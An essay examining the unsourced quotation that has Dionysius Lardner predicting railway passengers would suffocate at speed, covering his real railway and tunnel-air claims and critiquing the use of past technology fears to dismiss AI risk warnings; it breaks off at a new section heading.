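# The railway suffocation warning attributed to Dionysius Lardner, and its use in debates about AI risk

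## Who Lardner was and what he is said to have predicted

Dionysius Lardner (1793–1859) was an Irish lecturer and writer on science who was famous in his day. He is now known mainly for supposedly writing, "Rail travel at high speed is not possible because passengers, unable to breathe ..." People who quote this sentence give no source for it from Lardner's lifetime, and he may never have written it. They usually quote it to show how foolish past fears of technology look in hindsight. Some writers now use stories like this against people who warn that artificial intelligence could be catastrophic.

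Lardner did make other predictions about railways, and some of them were wrong, but he knew a fair amount about steam engines when he made them.

### Lardner's career

Lardner studied at Trinity College, Dublin, and wrote textbooks with worked examples that ordinary students could follow. He also lectured on the steam engine at the Dublin Mechanics' Institute, using a cutaway model to show the moving parts. Iggy McGovern describes these years in *Doing The Locomotion* (Dublin Review of Books, 2016), a review of A. L. Martin's biography *Villain of Steam*. In 1827 the new London University, now University College London, made Lardner its first professor of natural philosophy (roughly, physics) and astronomy. He left within a few years, after disputes over matters including his outside earnings, and concentrated on publishing. His *Cabinet Cyclopaedia*, an inexpensive series on general knowledge,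 eventually ran to 133 volumes. He paid famous contributors well, including Walter Scott, who wrote the history of Scotland, and Thomas Moore, who wrote the history of Ireland.

Lardner turned to railways in 1832, two years after the Liverpool and Manchester line opened. He soon added railway engineering and the results of his own experiments to his book on the steam engine, and by 1835 a House of Commons committee was calling him as an expert witness. He worried about accidents, and McGovern notes that he is credited with the first use in English of the word "derailed".

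Satirists were already mocking Lardner in the 1830s, and his caution about some technical prospects annoyed audiences whose hopes he had helped to raise. A scandal in 1840 ruined his reputation in Britain. He continued his career in the United States, where he lectured to audiences of up to two thousand, and later in Paris, where he wrote *Railway Economy*, a study of how railways make and lose money. Karl Marx quoted it in *Das Kapital*, and, according to the Dublin Review of Books, a twentieth-century economist saw in it something close to the modern theory of the firm. The book also contains what is still called Lardner's law of squares, which says that if goods can travel twice as far for the same cost, the area they can reach grows fourfold.

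Lardner was a fairly good railway specialist, but he was prone to making confident calculations about things nobody had yet built, such as how far a steamship could travel on the coal it carried.

### Three claims that retellings run together

The suffocation warning implies that speed alone, even in an open field, would stop a passenger from breathing. A single fast journey that passengers survive is enough to refute it.

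The worry about smoke in tunnels is separate and well documented. Locomotives burning coke left fumes behind them, and in the 1830s engineers, doctors and journalists argued about how bad the air would get. Lardner took part in that argument. Higher speed reduces the problem because passengers spend less time in the smoke. At thirty miles an hour, as Pragnell (2016) points out in *Early British Railway Tunnels*, a train covers a mile of tunnel in two minutes.

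Another prediction attributed to Lardner concerns a runaway train whose brake fails on a steep slope. In it, the passengers die because the carriages break up, not because they suffocate.

Retellings mix a claim about speed with a separate claim about tunnels. The Computer History Museum, in *Dionysius Lardner*, says he warned that high-speed steam travel was impossible because passengers "would asphyxiate in tunnels", and gives no source. The combination makes less sense than either claim alone, because a faster train spends less time in the tunnel.

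### The Box Tunnel dispute

The runaway claim comes from the dispute over the Great Western Railway, the line from London to Bristol. Its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, then in his twenties, wanted the track as level as possible, so he concentrated most of the unavoidable descent into two short, steep inclines. One was at Box, between Chippenham and Bath, mostly inside a tunnel. It dropped one foot for every hundred feet of track. According to Network Rail, the finished tunnel is 9,636 feet long, a little over 1.8 miles, and has that gradient throughout.

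In the usual account, Lardner told a parliamentary committee that a train whose brakes failed in the tunnel would reach more than 120 miles an hour, break up, and kill everyone aboard. Brunel replied that Lardner had ignored friction and air resistance.

The evidence for this exchange is thin. Pragnell repeats the 120 mph figure without citing a source. Spartacus Educational's *Box Tunnel* attributes the same warning to an unnamed MP, and Lardner was never an MP. The engineer's son, also called Isambard Brunel, describes the hearings at length in *The life of Isambard Kingdom Brunel, Civil Engineer* (1870) but does not mention the figure. He mentions Lardner there only in passing, saying that during eleven days of cross-examination in 1834 his father had to answer "questions suggested by Dr. Lardner". So Lardner was involved in the dispute, presumably by supplying questions to the other side's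 lawyers.

Some accounts date the tunnel exchange to 1833, which cannot be right, because the company had no Bill before Parliament until March 1834, as the younger Brunel records. That Bill covered only the two ends of the line, London to Reading and Bath to Bristol, and Box lies between them. The company applied for the whole route in 1835, and that year opponents attacked the "monstrous and extraordinary" tunnel directly. Sekon's *A History of the Great Western Railway* (1895) says opponents also argued in 1834 that the tunnel was impossible, which is plausible, since everyone knew the company meant to join the two ends eventually. The exchange therefore most likely took place in 1835, though 1834 is just possible. Brunel's own evidence survives in the Parliamentary Archives, and UK Parliament's *Opposed Private Bill Committee Evidence from Isambard Kingdom Brunel* dates it to 1835. If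 he answered Lardner before the committee, any record of his answer would probably be there.

Whatever its source, anyone can check the number. Suppose Lardner really did ignore friction and air. A train rolling downhill then turns all the energy of its fall into motion:

mgh = ½mv², so v = √(2gh)

Here m is the mass of the train, h is the vertical drop, v is the speed at the bottom and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 32.2 feet per second per second. The mass cancels, so the train's weight doesn't affect its final speed. Over 9,636 feet at a slope of 1 in 100, the train drops about 96 feet and reaches 79 feet per second, or 54 miles an hour, which is less than half the speed Lardner supposedly gave.

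Other assumptions about the slope do not remove the discrepancy. The Duke of Buccleuch told the House of Lords on 10 June 1835 that the planned tunnel would be a mile and three quarters long and fall 49 feet in a mile, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. The incline at Box, including the part outside the tunnel, was 2 miles 660 yards long by the younger Brunel's figures, and the line's other steep incline, at Wootton Bassett, was 1 mile 550 yards long.

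| Slope, starting from rest with no resistance | Drop | Speed at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnel as the Lords heard it described | 86 ft | 51 mph |
| Tunnel as built | 96 ft | 54 mph |
| Whole Box incline | 125 ft | 61 mph |
| Both steep inclines laid end to end | 195 ft | 76 mph |
| Slope needed for 120 mph | 481 ft | 120 mph |

On a gradient of 1 in 100, a train needs about nine miles of track, five times the length of the tunnel, to drop 481 feet. A train already moving when its brakes failed would have to enter the tunnel at about 107 mph to leave it at 120. According to the timetable Sekon prints, the company was promising to cover the 118 miles from London to Bristol in 4 hours 35 minutes, an average of about 26 mph. A train that entered the tunnel at that speed would leave it at about 60. When Brunel told the 1834 committee that he hoped one day to run at 100 mph, people in the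 room shouted with laughter.

Brunel's reported reply does not explain the 120 mph figure, because leaving out friction and air resistance gives only 54 mph. Lardner may have made a second mistake or had a much longer slope in mind, or the number may have grown in the retelling.

The charge that Lardner forgot friction is odd, because editions of his steam-engine book from before late 1838 give the resistance of a train on level rails as about seven and a half pounds per ton at any speed. That equals the pull of gravity on a slope of 1 in 300, so it would cancel a third of the pull at Box. With this resistance included, the train would leave the tunnel at about 44 mph and would need nearly fourteen miles of slope to reach 120 mph. The criticism is fair for air resistance. Lardner later admitted that he had left it out, and added that other railway engineers had reasoned in the same way.

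The worry behind the number was more reasonable than the number itself, because a train that breaks loose on a long slope is dangerous even at 50 mph. As late as September 1836, a Bristol newspaper reported that stationary engines would work the Box incline, which meant hauling trains up by rope. In May 1835 the *Morning Chronicle* had predicted that a rope five miles long would bring a "dreadful and recurring sacrifice of human life". Pragnell, who found both reports, guesses that this prediction referred to the rope breaking.

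Few people mention another expert's warning about Box Tunnel, perhaps because it turned out to be right. In 1842, a year after the tunnel opened, the geologist William Buckland told the Institution of Civil Engineers that rock would fall from the stretches Brunel had left without a masonry lining. Brunel wrote to him that such fears were "entirely unfounded", and the government's Inspector General of Railways reported that the bare rock was "perfectly strong and safe". Rock fell in the tunnel several times in 1845. One block weighed about a ton, and workmen were hit while the mail train waited at the tunnel mouth.

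### The North Star trials

Lardner and Brunel clashed again in 1838. Brunel had laid his rails seven feet apart, much wider than on other railways, and some of the company's shareholders wanted outside opinions on the results. Nicholas Wood, a respected railway engineer, helped assess the line, and Lardner carried out experiments. SteamIndex's *Nicholas Wood*, a reference page on him, treats his association with Lardner as bad luck and calls Lardner's hypotheses "ridiculous", which is too harsh on at least one of them.

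In one set of experiments Lardner let trains roll down slopes with no engine. The faster they went, the more slowly they gained speed, until they stopped accelerating. At that point the resistance must equal the pull of gravity along the slope, which on a 1 in 100 slope is a hundredth of the train's weight. This contradicted the assumption of engineers of the time that resistance was the same at every speed, which would have made the trains gain speed at a steady rate all the way down. A train of tall coaches also met more resistance than a train of low wagons of the same weight, and the obvious difference between the two was the amount of air they had to push aside.

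Lardner had found by measurement that a train running without brakes down a long slope stops accelerating once it reaches a certain speed. This was good work, and it is also the best answer to the runaway calculation.

Lardner then relied too heavily on air resistance as an explanation. He tested *North Star*, the company's best locomotive, and found that it could pull 82 tons at 33 mph but only 16 tons at 41 mph, and that it burned far too much fuel at the higher speed. He attributed this to air resistance, which he thought was especially strong for Brunel's wide engines.

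Brunel and his locomotive superintendent, Daniel Gooch, ran their own tests on the same engine, the *North Star*, and found that its blast pipe was too small. The blast pipe is the nozzle that sends used steam up the chimney, drawing fresh air through the fire. If it is too narrow, steam backs up and pushes against the pistons, and the strong draught pulls half-burnt coke out of the fire. Both effects waste power and fuel, and both get worse as the engine works faster. The engine improved immediately once they corrected the pipe, and Brunel took the result to the company's directors. Lardner was right that air resistance grew with speed, but he had blamed it for losses caused by the pipe.

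### Terms in the argument about AI

People who cite Lardner against AI risk warnings are making an argument about probability. They argue that experts have raised alarms before and little came of them, so little will come of this one. An AI risk warning is a claim that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, up to human extinction. A technopanic is public alarm out of proportion to the harm a new technology does. A false alarm is a warning of harm that would not have happened even if nobody had acted on the warning. This excludes cases where people listened and fixed the problem. A reference class is the set of past cases that someone compares with a new case to judge how likely an outcome is. The base rate is the share of those cases in which the outcome occurred, so it depends on whether the person counting includes Buckland as well as Lardner.

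## Where the suffocation claim came from

People who quote the suffocation sentence seem to copy it from one another. The copies usually give Lardner's job and dates, which makes them look better researched than they are.

### The trail of copies

A volunteer-edited online encyclopaedia once included the sentence in its article on Lardner, citing a 56-page children's book. An editor pointed out on the article's discussion page that the book gave no source. The article no longer includes the sentence.

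The sentence was in circulation by December 2009, when Kottke's blog post *15 failed predictions about the future* (2009) repeated it from a list of bad forecasts. The post credits it to "Dr. Dionysys Larder", and the two misspellings suggest that whoever typed the name was not copying it from one of Lardner's books.

A columnist in the *Madera Tribune*, a Californian newspaper, used the same words while arguing against a high-speed line through the town. Hooniverse's *Thursday Trivia*, a quiz on a motoring blog, quotes the column but says there is no record of Lardner holding this opinion. The blogger thinks the idea was a common myth of the time, in which a train at perhaps 55 mph would trap its passengers in a bubble of air. The blogger gives no source for that either, and adds that it is "something Lardner would have said". The attribution probably survives because Lardner did get things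 wrong about railways, which makes it sound plausible.

The claim is older than these copies, but the older version doesn't name anyone who made it. Arthur C. Clarke's *Profiles of the Future*, first published in 1962, opens with a chapter about experts who wrongly called things impossible. In the 1999 text, which Arsov (2025) reproduces at length in *Quotes*, Clarke writes that when the first locomotives were being built, critics warned that "suffocation lay in wait" for anyone who went faster than twenty miles an hour. He gives no name, date or publication for these critics, though elsewhere in the chapter he dates a hostile review in *Nature* to 14 March 1936 and Vannevar Bush's dismissal of long-range missiles to 3 December 1945.

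Twenty miles an hour is also an odd place to draw the line. Racehorses gallop at well over thirty, and their jockeys can breathe.

Clarke's version is the earliest cited here, dating from 1962, or a little later if he added the line in a revision. Someone may later have attached Lardner's name to an anonymous story. Something similar happened to the tale of the American official who wanted to close the Patent Office because everything had already been invented. In the 2017 introduction to Morgan and Langford's *Facts & Fallacies*, a collection of bad predictions first published in 1981, David Langford admits that the first edition printed this story as fact, without naming the official. Other people attributed it to Charles Duell, who ran the Patent Office in 1899, and Ronald Reagan's speechwriters put it into a school address in 1987. The closest thing to an original that Langford gives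 is a joke in *Punch*.

The attribution to Lardner could still turn up in an older collection, such as Christopher Cerf and Victor Navasky's *The Experts Speak* (1984). That would show the attribution is older, but it wouldn't be stronger evidence that Lardner made the claim unless the collection cited a source from his lifetime.

The wording is also weak evidence that the quotation was invented later. Writers of the period usually wrote of "railway travelling", and "rail travel at high speed" sounds like twentieth-century English. But somebody could have paraphrased a real remark.

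Stories of this type are older than the railways. According to *Railway Adventures and Anecdotes*, Lord Campbell was seriously advised to stop for a day at York on his first coach journey from Scotland to London. Several passengers who went straight through had supposedly died of apoplexy from travelling at eight miles an hour.

### What Lardner said about tunnels

In January 1836 *The Times* quoted at length from an essay by Lardner on steam power, including his views on the air in tunnels. Hardly anyone had experience of locomotives pulling passengers through tunnels. Robert Stephenson, the engineer of the London and Birmingham Railway, had told the House of Lords in 1835 that until recently he had not known of any tunnel where this was done.

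Lardner compared tunnels at Leeds and at Glenfield, near Leicester. The Leeds tunnel was 700 yards long, 22 feet wide and 17 feet high, with three ventilation shafts. About 400 people a day went through it behind an engine burning coke, and he reported that they generally didn't object. The Glenfield tunnel was about a mile long and had eight shafts. There, even in a closed carriage, "the annoyance is very great", and he thought passengers on a busy line would never tolerate it. He recommended shafts no more than 200 yards apart.

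In these passages, Lardner complains about discomfort and proposes a remedy. He does not describe anyone suffocating, and his complaint does not concern the train's speed.

The remedy does not fit his own examples very well. Eight evenly spaced shafts divide a mile into nine stretches of about 196 yards, so Glenfield already roughly met his standard and was still unpleasant. The stretches at Leeds would average 175 yards, only slightly shorter. The tunnel's width probably mattered more. Glenfield had room for only one track, so less air surrounded the train to dilute the smoke.

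Some doctors went much further than Lardner. In July 1836, a medical witness at a House of Lords inquiry into the proposed Brighton railway said he would not let his patients travel on a line with a tunnel. He worried about damp, coke gases, and the "effluvia of passengers", and thought the stagnant air might carry scarlet fever or smallpox.

John Herapath, the editor of the *Railway Magazine*, called tunnels "holes of impurity" and wanted companies to haul trains over hills on inclined planes instead, even if this cost more. He was also assistant engineer on a proposed Brighton line that its promoter advertised as having no tunnels. He did print three reports favourable to tunnels by doctors and scientists, but he introduced them as "the best specimens of twaddle" he had seen on the subject.

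One of those reports concerned Primrose Hill tunnel in London. The doctors made several trips through it and found the air dry and free from smell. They concluded that a properly built tunnel was no more dangerous than an open railway or a turnpike road. But the tunnel was not yet open to through traffic, so few trains had used it when they tested the air.

Two items from the period come closer to the suffocation sentence, but neither is by Lardner. In one, an early passenger in the narrow Tyler Hill tunnel, near Canterbury, described a growing "feeling of suffocation" and doubted he would have survived a tunnel twice as long. A rope pulled the train, so he breathed no engine smoke. The tunnel is a little under half a mile long and the trip took about three and a half minutes, so he was travelling at about eight miles an hour. He was presumably frightened by the dark and the closeness of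 the walls.

The other item is a list of objections opponents had raised to the Great Western Railway's Bill. The *Bristol Mercury* printed it in March 1838, taking it from a book by the physician Neil Arnott, who thought the objections childish. Alongside impure air, damp, cold, darkness and noise, the list includes "rapid passage through the air". So somebody in the 1830s apparently worried that moving fast through air could harm people. The newspaper doesn't connect this worry with Lardner, and the phrase doesn't make clear what the harm would be.

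### Gibbs's calculation

An engineer named Gibbs tried to settle the question of tunnel air by calculation. Grace's Guide's *Engineers and Mechanics Encyclopedia 1839* reprints his calculations and blames the alarm on "timid and ignorant persons" and on people with a stake in lines without tunnels. Gibbs was less dismissive and thought engineers should avoid tunnels where they reasonably could.

He imagined a train weighing 100 tons, engine included, going through a tunnel one mile long:

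- Experience on the Liverpool and Manchester Railway showed that an engine burned less than half a pound of coke per ton per mile. At half a pound, the train burns 50 lb.
- Ten pounds of coke turns one cubic foot of water into steam, so 50 lb turns five cubic feet into steam.
- The fire needs about 2,000 cubic feet of air for each cubic foot of water, which makes 10,000 cubic feet of fouled air.
- A tunnel 30 feet high with a cross-section of 800 square feet holds 800 × 5,280 = 4,224,000 cubic feet of air per mile.

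The fouled air is therefore 1 part in 422. The chemistry is sound, since Gibbs allows 200 cubic feet of air per pound of coke and burning a pound of pure carbon takes about 150.

The problem is that he assumed a single train in a very large tunnel, on track that was level enough for the Liverpool and Manchester coke figure to apply. He also assumed the fumes would spread evenly through the whole mile, when in practice they stay near the train that produced them.

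The result changes a lot with more ordinary numbers. The Leeds tunnel, at 22 feet by 17, had a cross-section of at most 374 square feet, less than half the area Gibbs used. By the resistance figure in Lardner's book, pulling a train up a slope of 1 in 100 also takes about four times the force needed on level track, so it should burn roughly four times the coke.

| Conditions in a one-mile tunnel | Fouled air | Share of tunnel air |
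|---|---|---|
| Gibbs's tunnel, one train, level | 10,000 cu ft | 1 in 422 |
| Gibbs's tunnel, one train climbing 1 in 100 | 40,000 cu ft | 1 in 106 |
| Leeds-sized tunnel, one train, level | 10,000 cu ft | 1 in 197 |
| Leeds-sized tunnel, one train climbing 1 in 100 | 40,000 cu ft | 1 in 49 |
| The same, after five trains with no clearing between them | 200,000 cu ft | 1 in 10 |

The most dangerous gas in the fumes is carbon monoxide, which forms when a fire gets too little air. If it makes up 5 per cent of the fouled air, which is on the high side, passengers breathe about 120 parts per million when the fouled air is diluted to 1 part in 422. Two minutes of that would do them no noticeable harm. At 1 part in 10 they breathe 5,000 parts per million, which can kill in under half an hour. Gibbs was right about the journey he described, but his calculation does not cover a busy tunnel or a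 train that stops in one.

### Tunnel air after the 1830s

Millions of passengers went through tunnels and very few were harmed by the air, but the smoke was a nuisance on steep or busy lines. In 1862 the American engineer Charles Storer visited Box Tunnel, where Lardner is supposed to have predicted runaway trains. He found that a single train climbing the slope filled the tunnel with smoke and produced "perfect darkness", despite the ventilation shafts. He decided that the best way to clear it was to send a fast train down the slope with its steam shut off.

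The Metropolitan Railway in London had the heavy traffic that Gibbs left out. In June 1894, according to Hansard, an MP asked the President of the Board of Trade what the company was doing about foul air in its tunnels. The company said it could improve the air only if local authorities let it cut openings in the roads above. The MP then suggested electric trains, which some American railways already used, and the minister agreed that they would help. Electric trains took over the central part of the line in 1905.

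Fumes in a railway tunnel did eventually kill more than 500 people. In March 1944, a steam-hauled goods train carrying hundreds of unofficial passengers stalled while climbing through a tunnel near Balvano in southern Italy. The engines kept burning poor-quality coal, and most of the victims died of carbon monoxide poisoning.

At Balvano, a train burning bad fuel got stuck on a steep slope in a narrow tunnel. The people who worried about tunnel air in the 1830s were right that it could kill, but they greatly overestimated the risk to ordinary passengers. The disaster doesn't support the claim that high speed would suffocate passengers, because the train had stopped when they died. Lardner's own position, that some tunnels were nasty and needed better ventilation, holds up well.

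### Breathing at speed

By the 1850s doctors could measure whether speed affected breathing. Scientific American's *Wear of the System by Railway Traveling* (1858) describes experiments that Edward Smith, a physician at a London chest hospital, had presented to the Royal Society. Some people suspected that express trains were bad for the mind, and Smith wanted to know how much wear a journey caused to the body, not whether passengers could suffocate.

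Smith used a spirometer to record how much air he breathed while riding in all three classes of carriage and on the engine. He ran 73 series of experiments, at speeds up to 55 mph. Compared with sitting quietly, he breathed about 150 cubic inches more per minute in first class, 200 more in second class and 250 more (about four litres) on the engine.

A passenger breathes more air in a moving train than at rest. The effect was strongest at 30 to 40 mph and weaker at 55, so speed was not the main reason. Smith attributed the increase to shaking, because the body works harder to steady itself in a rough carriage. He seems to have been his own main subject. That would be a problem for a fine comparison between classes of carriage, but it hardly matters for whether a person can breathe at 55 mph.

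Lardner had good reason to know this twenty years earlier, because in his 1838 trials the locomotive *North Star* reached 41 mph, presumably with people on board taking the readings.

### The steamship and Bavarian stories

Lardner is also famous for supposedly proving that no steamship could cross the Atlantic. The Computer History Museum repeats this and gives water resistance as his reason. This legend does have a basis in a real statement.

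In the usual account, Lardner told a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science in 1836 that a direct voyage between New York and Liverpool was "perfectly chimerical", and that people might as well talk of sailing to the moon. He said a steamer could in practice travel at most 2,080 miles before it needed more coal. Brunel was planning a voyage of about 3,500 miles, from Bristol to New York.

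Brunel's answer was to build a bigger ship. If a ship keeps its proportions and its length is L, the coal it can carry grows with L³, while the resistance of the water at a given speed grows only with L². The distance it can go on one load of coal is the first divided by the second:

range ∝ L³ / L² = L

Doubling a ship's length, width and depth doubles its range. If 2,080 miles was the correct range for the steamers of the day, a ship about 1.7 times as long, wide and deep could travel 3,500. Brunel's *Great Western* reached New York in 1838 with about 200 tons of coal left.

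People were soon saying that Lardner had called any Atlantic crossing by steam impossible. After a politician and a Boston farming journal repeated the story, Scientific American's *Scientific Men Misrepresented* (1853) replied that Lardner never made such an assertion, that the claim had passed through "a thousand careless newspapers", and that he had affirmed the opposite on pages 295 to 297 of his own book on steam. The book title it gives seems to belong to an edition of about 1851, long after the *Great Western* had sailed. If so, those pages are Lardner's defence of himself and a poor guide to what he told an audience in 1836.

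The two accounts can be reconciled. Ireland is less than 2,000 miles from Newfoundland, so by Lardner's own limit a steamer could cross the Atlantic and take on coal on the other side. He ruled out only going straight to New York. The younger Brunel, who had no reason to be kind to him, describes the dispute in the chapter headings of his 1870 biography as one about the "probable Failure" of a line of steamships. Lardner was wrong about that, so *Scientific American* was too generous to him. But it was right about the legend, because "this service will probably fail" is a much weaker claim than "this is physically impossible".

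A German story resembles the suffocation sentence more closely. In about 1835 the Royal Bavarian Medical College supposedly warned that travel by steam engine would cause *delirium furiosum*, a kind of raving madness. Gizmodo presents the warning as a real, formal study, but others say no such document exists. The approximate date casts doubt on the story, since a medical board's formal opinion would normally carry an exact one. Germany's first steam railway, from Nuremberg to Fürth, opened in December 1835, so the board's records for 1835 and 1836 are the place to look. Unless the document is found, the story is no better supported than Lardner's sentence.

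### Whether Lardner ever said it

The explicit doubts about the suffocation sentence come from the motoring blogger and the encyclopaedia editor. Neither relies on a named historian, and both object only that a source is missing, so it would be wrong to say that historians have debunked the sentence.

Failing to find a source doesn't show that Lardner never said it. He lectured for many years, and much of what he said was probably never written down. He could have made a careless remark that was recorded only in a local newspaper, or not recorded at all.

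Still, he probably didn't say that fast trains would suffocate their passengers. His documented complaint about tunnels was that they were unpleasant, and he had travelled by train often enough to know that passengers could breathe. Satirists were already mocking him in the 1830s and would have delighted in such a claim, so there ought to be a trace of it from that decade. The best test would be a search of British and American newspapers printed before his death in 1859. One dated report would overturn this conclusion, while an unsuccessful search would strengthen it without proving it.

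## How stories of past technology fears are used against AI warnings

People who use history to answer AI risk warnings can simply say that people once feared trains, without citing Lardner. Sarah Guo, who founded the venture capital firm Conviction, gave a typical version of this argument in DealBook Summit's *The A.I. Revolution* (2024), a panel discussion moderated by the journalist Kevin Roose. Guo was not worried about AI wiping out humanity, because such fears were normal in the history of technology. She said people had once seen "the end of the world" in everything from trains to electricity. Writers who make the same case at greater length, such as the policy analyst James Lewis and the columnist George Pitcher, don't mention Lardner either.

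### Pessimists Archive

Many of these stories come from Pessimists Archive, a project that collects newspaper clippings and articles showing past worries about new things. Louis Anslow founded it, and Jason Feifer, a magazine editor, hosted its podcast. Anslow's articles for the project cover the campaigns against the Walkman and against beepers, and a century of predictions that robots were about to take all the jobs. Its supporters back it "in the name of encouraging and defending technological progress", so it is openly an advocacy project.

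Feifer (2018), in *Why do we keep panicking over tech?*, summed up what he and Anslow had learned from years of reading old alarms. People have little idea how an innovation will affect the world in the long run, he wrote, and "the impact is almost never as bad as predicted". One of his examples is the phonograph, which Philadelphia banned from a city park because, a medical journal reported in 1890, it might injure people's ears. Feifer was writing about phones and social media, not AI, and he allowed that today's fears might turn out to be justified. His point about how little people can foresee also counts against confident optimism about new technology.

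At least one item in the collection is an underestimate of computers rather than a fear about them. It is a 1987 headline from a North Dakota newspaper about students leaving computing as the "fad fades".

The AI researcher Andrew Ng has praised Pessimists Archive. In an endorsement that the site reprints, he wonders whether it will one day feature today's statements about human extinction, once the alarm has died down.

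### The word "technopanic"

Sociologists have written about moral panics since the early 1970s, when Stanley Cohen studied the British press's alarm over fights between rival groups of teenagers. By 2008, the media scholar Alice Marwick was using "technopanic" for a moral panic about a current technology, though others may have used the word before her. She studied how press coverage contributed to proposed laws during the alarm over internet pornography in 1996 and the later alarm over sexual predators on the social network MySpace.

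Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who generally opposes precautionary regulation, brought the word "technopanic" into arguments about technology policy, notably in a 2013 law journal article. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024), a paper for the Abundance Institute, quotes his definition, which covers "intense public, political, and academic responses" to media or technologies, whether new or already in use. This definition doesn't require the response to be excessive, so an intense reaction to a real danger also counts as a technopanic, although most people who hear the word will take it to mean that the fear is silly. Anyone who uses it as a criticism still has to show that the alarm is out of proportion to the danger.

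### What the critics of AI warnings claim

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen makes the broadest historical claim. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) writes that every important new technology of the past, including electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet, set off a moral panic that convinced people it would destroy the world, society, or both. He cites Pessimists Archive as his evidence. When the essay appeared, Fortune (2023) pointed out that AI was central to many of the start-ups he invests in.

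Andreessen accepts that many new technologies have had bad results, and that a panic doesn't prove there is nothing to worry about. He rejects the idea that AI will decide to kill everyone as a "category error", arguing that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, so it has no goals and can't want anything. This argument doesn't depend on history, and if it is wrong, the harmlessness of an earlier technology such as radio doesn't show that AI is safe.

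James Lewis goes further in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS. He calls AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong, and says of the people giving the warnings, "The question is not whether they are right, since they are not". Most of his examples, including predictions of famine, overpopulation and the end of cheap oil, have nothing to do with new technology.

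One of Lewis's examples is weaker than it looks. He mocks a pundit who said in 2019 that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions of people, and replies that Covid-19 killed 7 million over three years. That is roughly the number of deaths that governments reported, but the World Health Organization estimated that about 15 million more people than usual died in 2020 and 2021 alone. The pundit's number may have been somewhat too high, but the warning was reasonable.

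*AI alarmism is all too human* (Pitcher, 2026) also begins with a past technology fear, which Pitcher found through Pessimists Archive. In the 1990s, people predicted that SATAN, a program that searched computer networks for security holes, would lead to fraud and chaos in the financial markets. Pitcher says the predictions failed "because it was a controlled tool", but that can't be the reason, since its developers released it free on the internet in 1995. A likelier reason is that network administrators could also run it and repair the holes it found.

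Pitcher then largely abandons the historical argument and decides that AI alarm has less in common with old technology scares than with conspiracy theories, such as the one about microchips in Covid vaccines. A *No sacred cows* column in The Spectator Australia similarly treats AI warnings as a replacement for climate alarmism, which it says the public has tired of. Both writers explain why people might believe in a catastrophe, but their explanations don't show whether one is coming.

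Weiss-Blatt and colleagues are more careful. They say that AI can pose real threats and that many of its critics argue sensibly. They object to the rhetoric, and list signs of a technopanic, including religious language, references to *The Terminator* and demands for sweeping controls, though a true warning could show all of these signs. They also write that the reaction against AI feels unprecedented "because it is", since nobody blamed Mark Zuckerberg for wiping out humanity even when criticism of Facebook was at its height. This makes it harder to present the alarm about AI as the usual alarm about new technology.

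At the DealBook panel, Roose raised a different complaint, which people often confuse with the historical one. He said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because companies kept releasing new systems and the world didn't end. This complaint concerns the record of AI warnings themselves, which is still short. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field and among the best known for such warnings, said in 2023 that AI smarter than humans might arrive in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can say he was wrong until 2043. People also cite OpenAI's decision in 2019 to hold back its language model GPT-2, but the company was worried about misuse such as disinformation, not extinction.

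### The argument in four steps

Put together, the historical argument goes like this:

1. People feared many new technologies.
2. Those fears proved wrong.
3. AI risk warnings are of the same kind.
4. So AI risk warnings are probably wrong.

People draw two different lessons from past false alarms about technology. The stronger lesson, which Lewis draws, is that warnings about AI can be dismissed without further study. The more modest lesson is that anyone raising a new alarm should provide good evidence, because so many earlier ones proved false.

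A little arithmetic shows how far apart these are. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a probability in the light of evidence, says:

new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

The strength of the evidence is how many times likelier it would be if the warning were true than if it were false. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 100 past warnings of disaster came true. The odds on a new warning then start at 1 to 99. Evidence that is twice as likely if the warning is true raises them to 2 to 99, or about 2 per cent. Evidence that is 50 times as likely raises them to 50 to 99, or about one in three. Someone who draws the modest lesson starts with low odds and then adjusts them for the evidence, while someone who draws the strong lesson keeps the starting odds whatever the evidence.

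Weiss-Blatt and colleagues mostly hold the modest view, but they go beyond it in one recommendation, that policymakers act on actual harms rather than hypothetical ones. This can work for algorithmic discrimination or invasions of privacy, because the first cases do limited damage and governments can learn from them, but it gives no guidance on a harm that has to be prevented the first time.

### Whether anyone thought trains would end the world

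People did fear railways. Apart from the worry about tunnel air, the best example is railway madness. Victorian doctors suggested in medical journals that the jolting and speed of trains could injure the brain, and that a passenger might seem well until he suddenly turned violent mid-journey. Newspapers spread alarming stories about railway madmen, and by-laws required insane passengers to travel in a separate carriage. Unlike the supposed Bavarian warning about raving madness, this fear is documented, and critics of AI warnings could cite it as an example of worried experts, an excited press and clumsy rules.

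But a madman in a railway carriage endangers only the other passengers. Nobody is known to have argued that trains would kill everyone on Earth, and Guo presumably meant "the end of the world" loosely. According to Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), the early Industrial Revolution produced no apocalyptic fear of technology. When Benjamin Franklin saw the first hot air balloons, he realised that they would change warfare and hoped this would teach kings that war was foolish.

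Electricity, Guo's other example, is much the same. In 1889, after several other fatal accidents, New Yorkers watched a lineman named John Feeks die in the tangle of wires above a Manhattan street. The public was frightened and angry about the wires rather than electricity in general.

In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because he feared it might make a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists had already checked and agreed that it was safe. This false alarm is a much closer match for warnings that AI could cause human extinction than any fear about trains.

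Nuclear weapons are the other, harder case. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues quote the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who wrote in 1951 that humanity faced "the end of human life, perhaps of all life on our planet" before the century was over, unless a single world government took control of the major weapons. He was wrong, since the century ended with no world government and no nuclear war, but the danger he described was real. Lewis says in the CSIS commentary that a full nuclear war would have killed hundreds of millions, and he calls nuclear weapons the one technology that really threatens humanity's existence. His list of panics that all proved wrong works only because it omits the fear of nuclear weapons.

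People have feared many new technologies, if we count fears of any harm, from ear injuries to bad morals. Fears that a technology would destroy humanity are rare, and the two clearest cases support different conclusions.

### Whether the old fears were wrong

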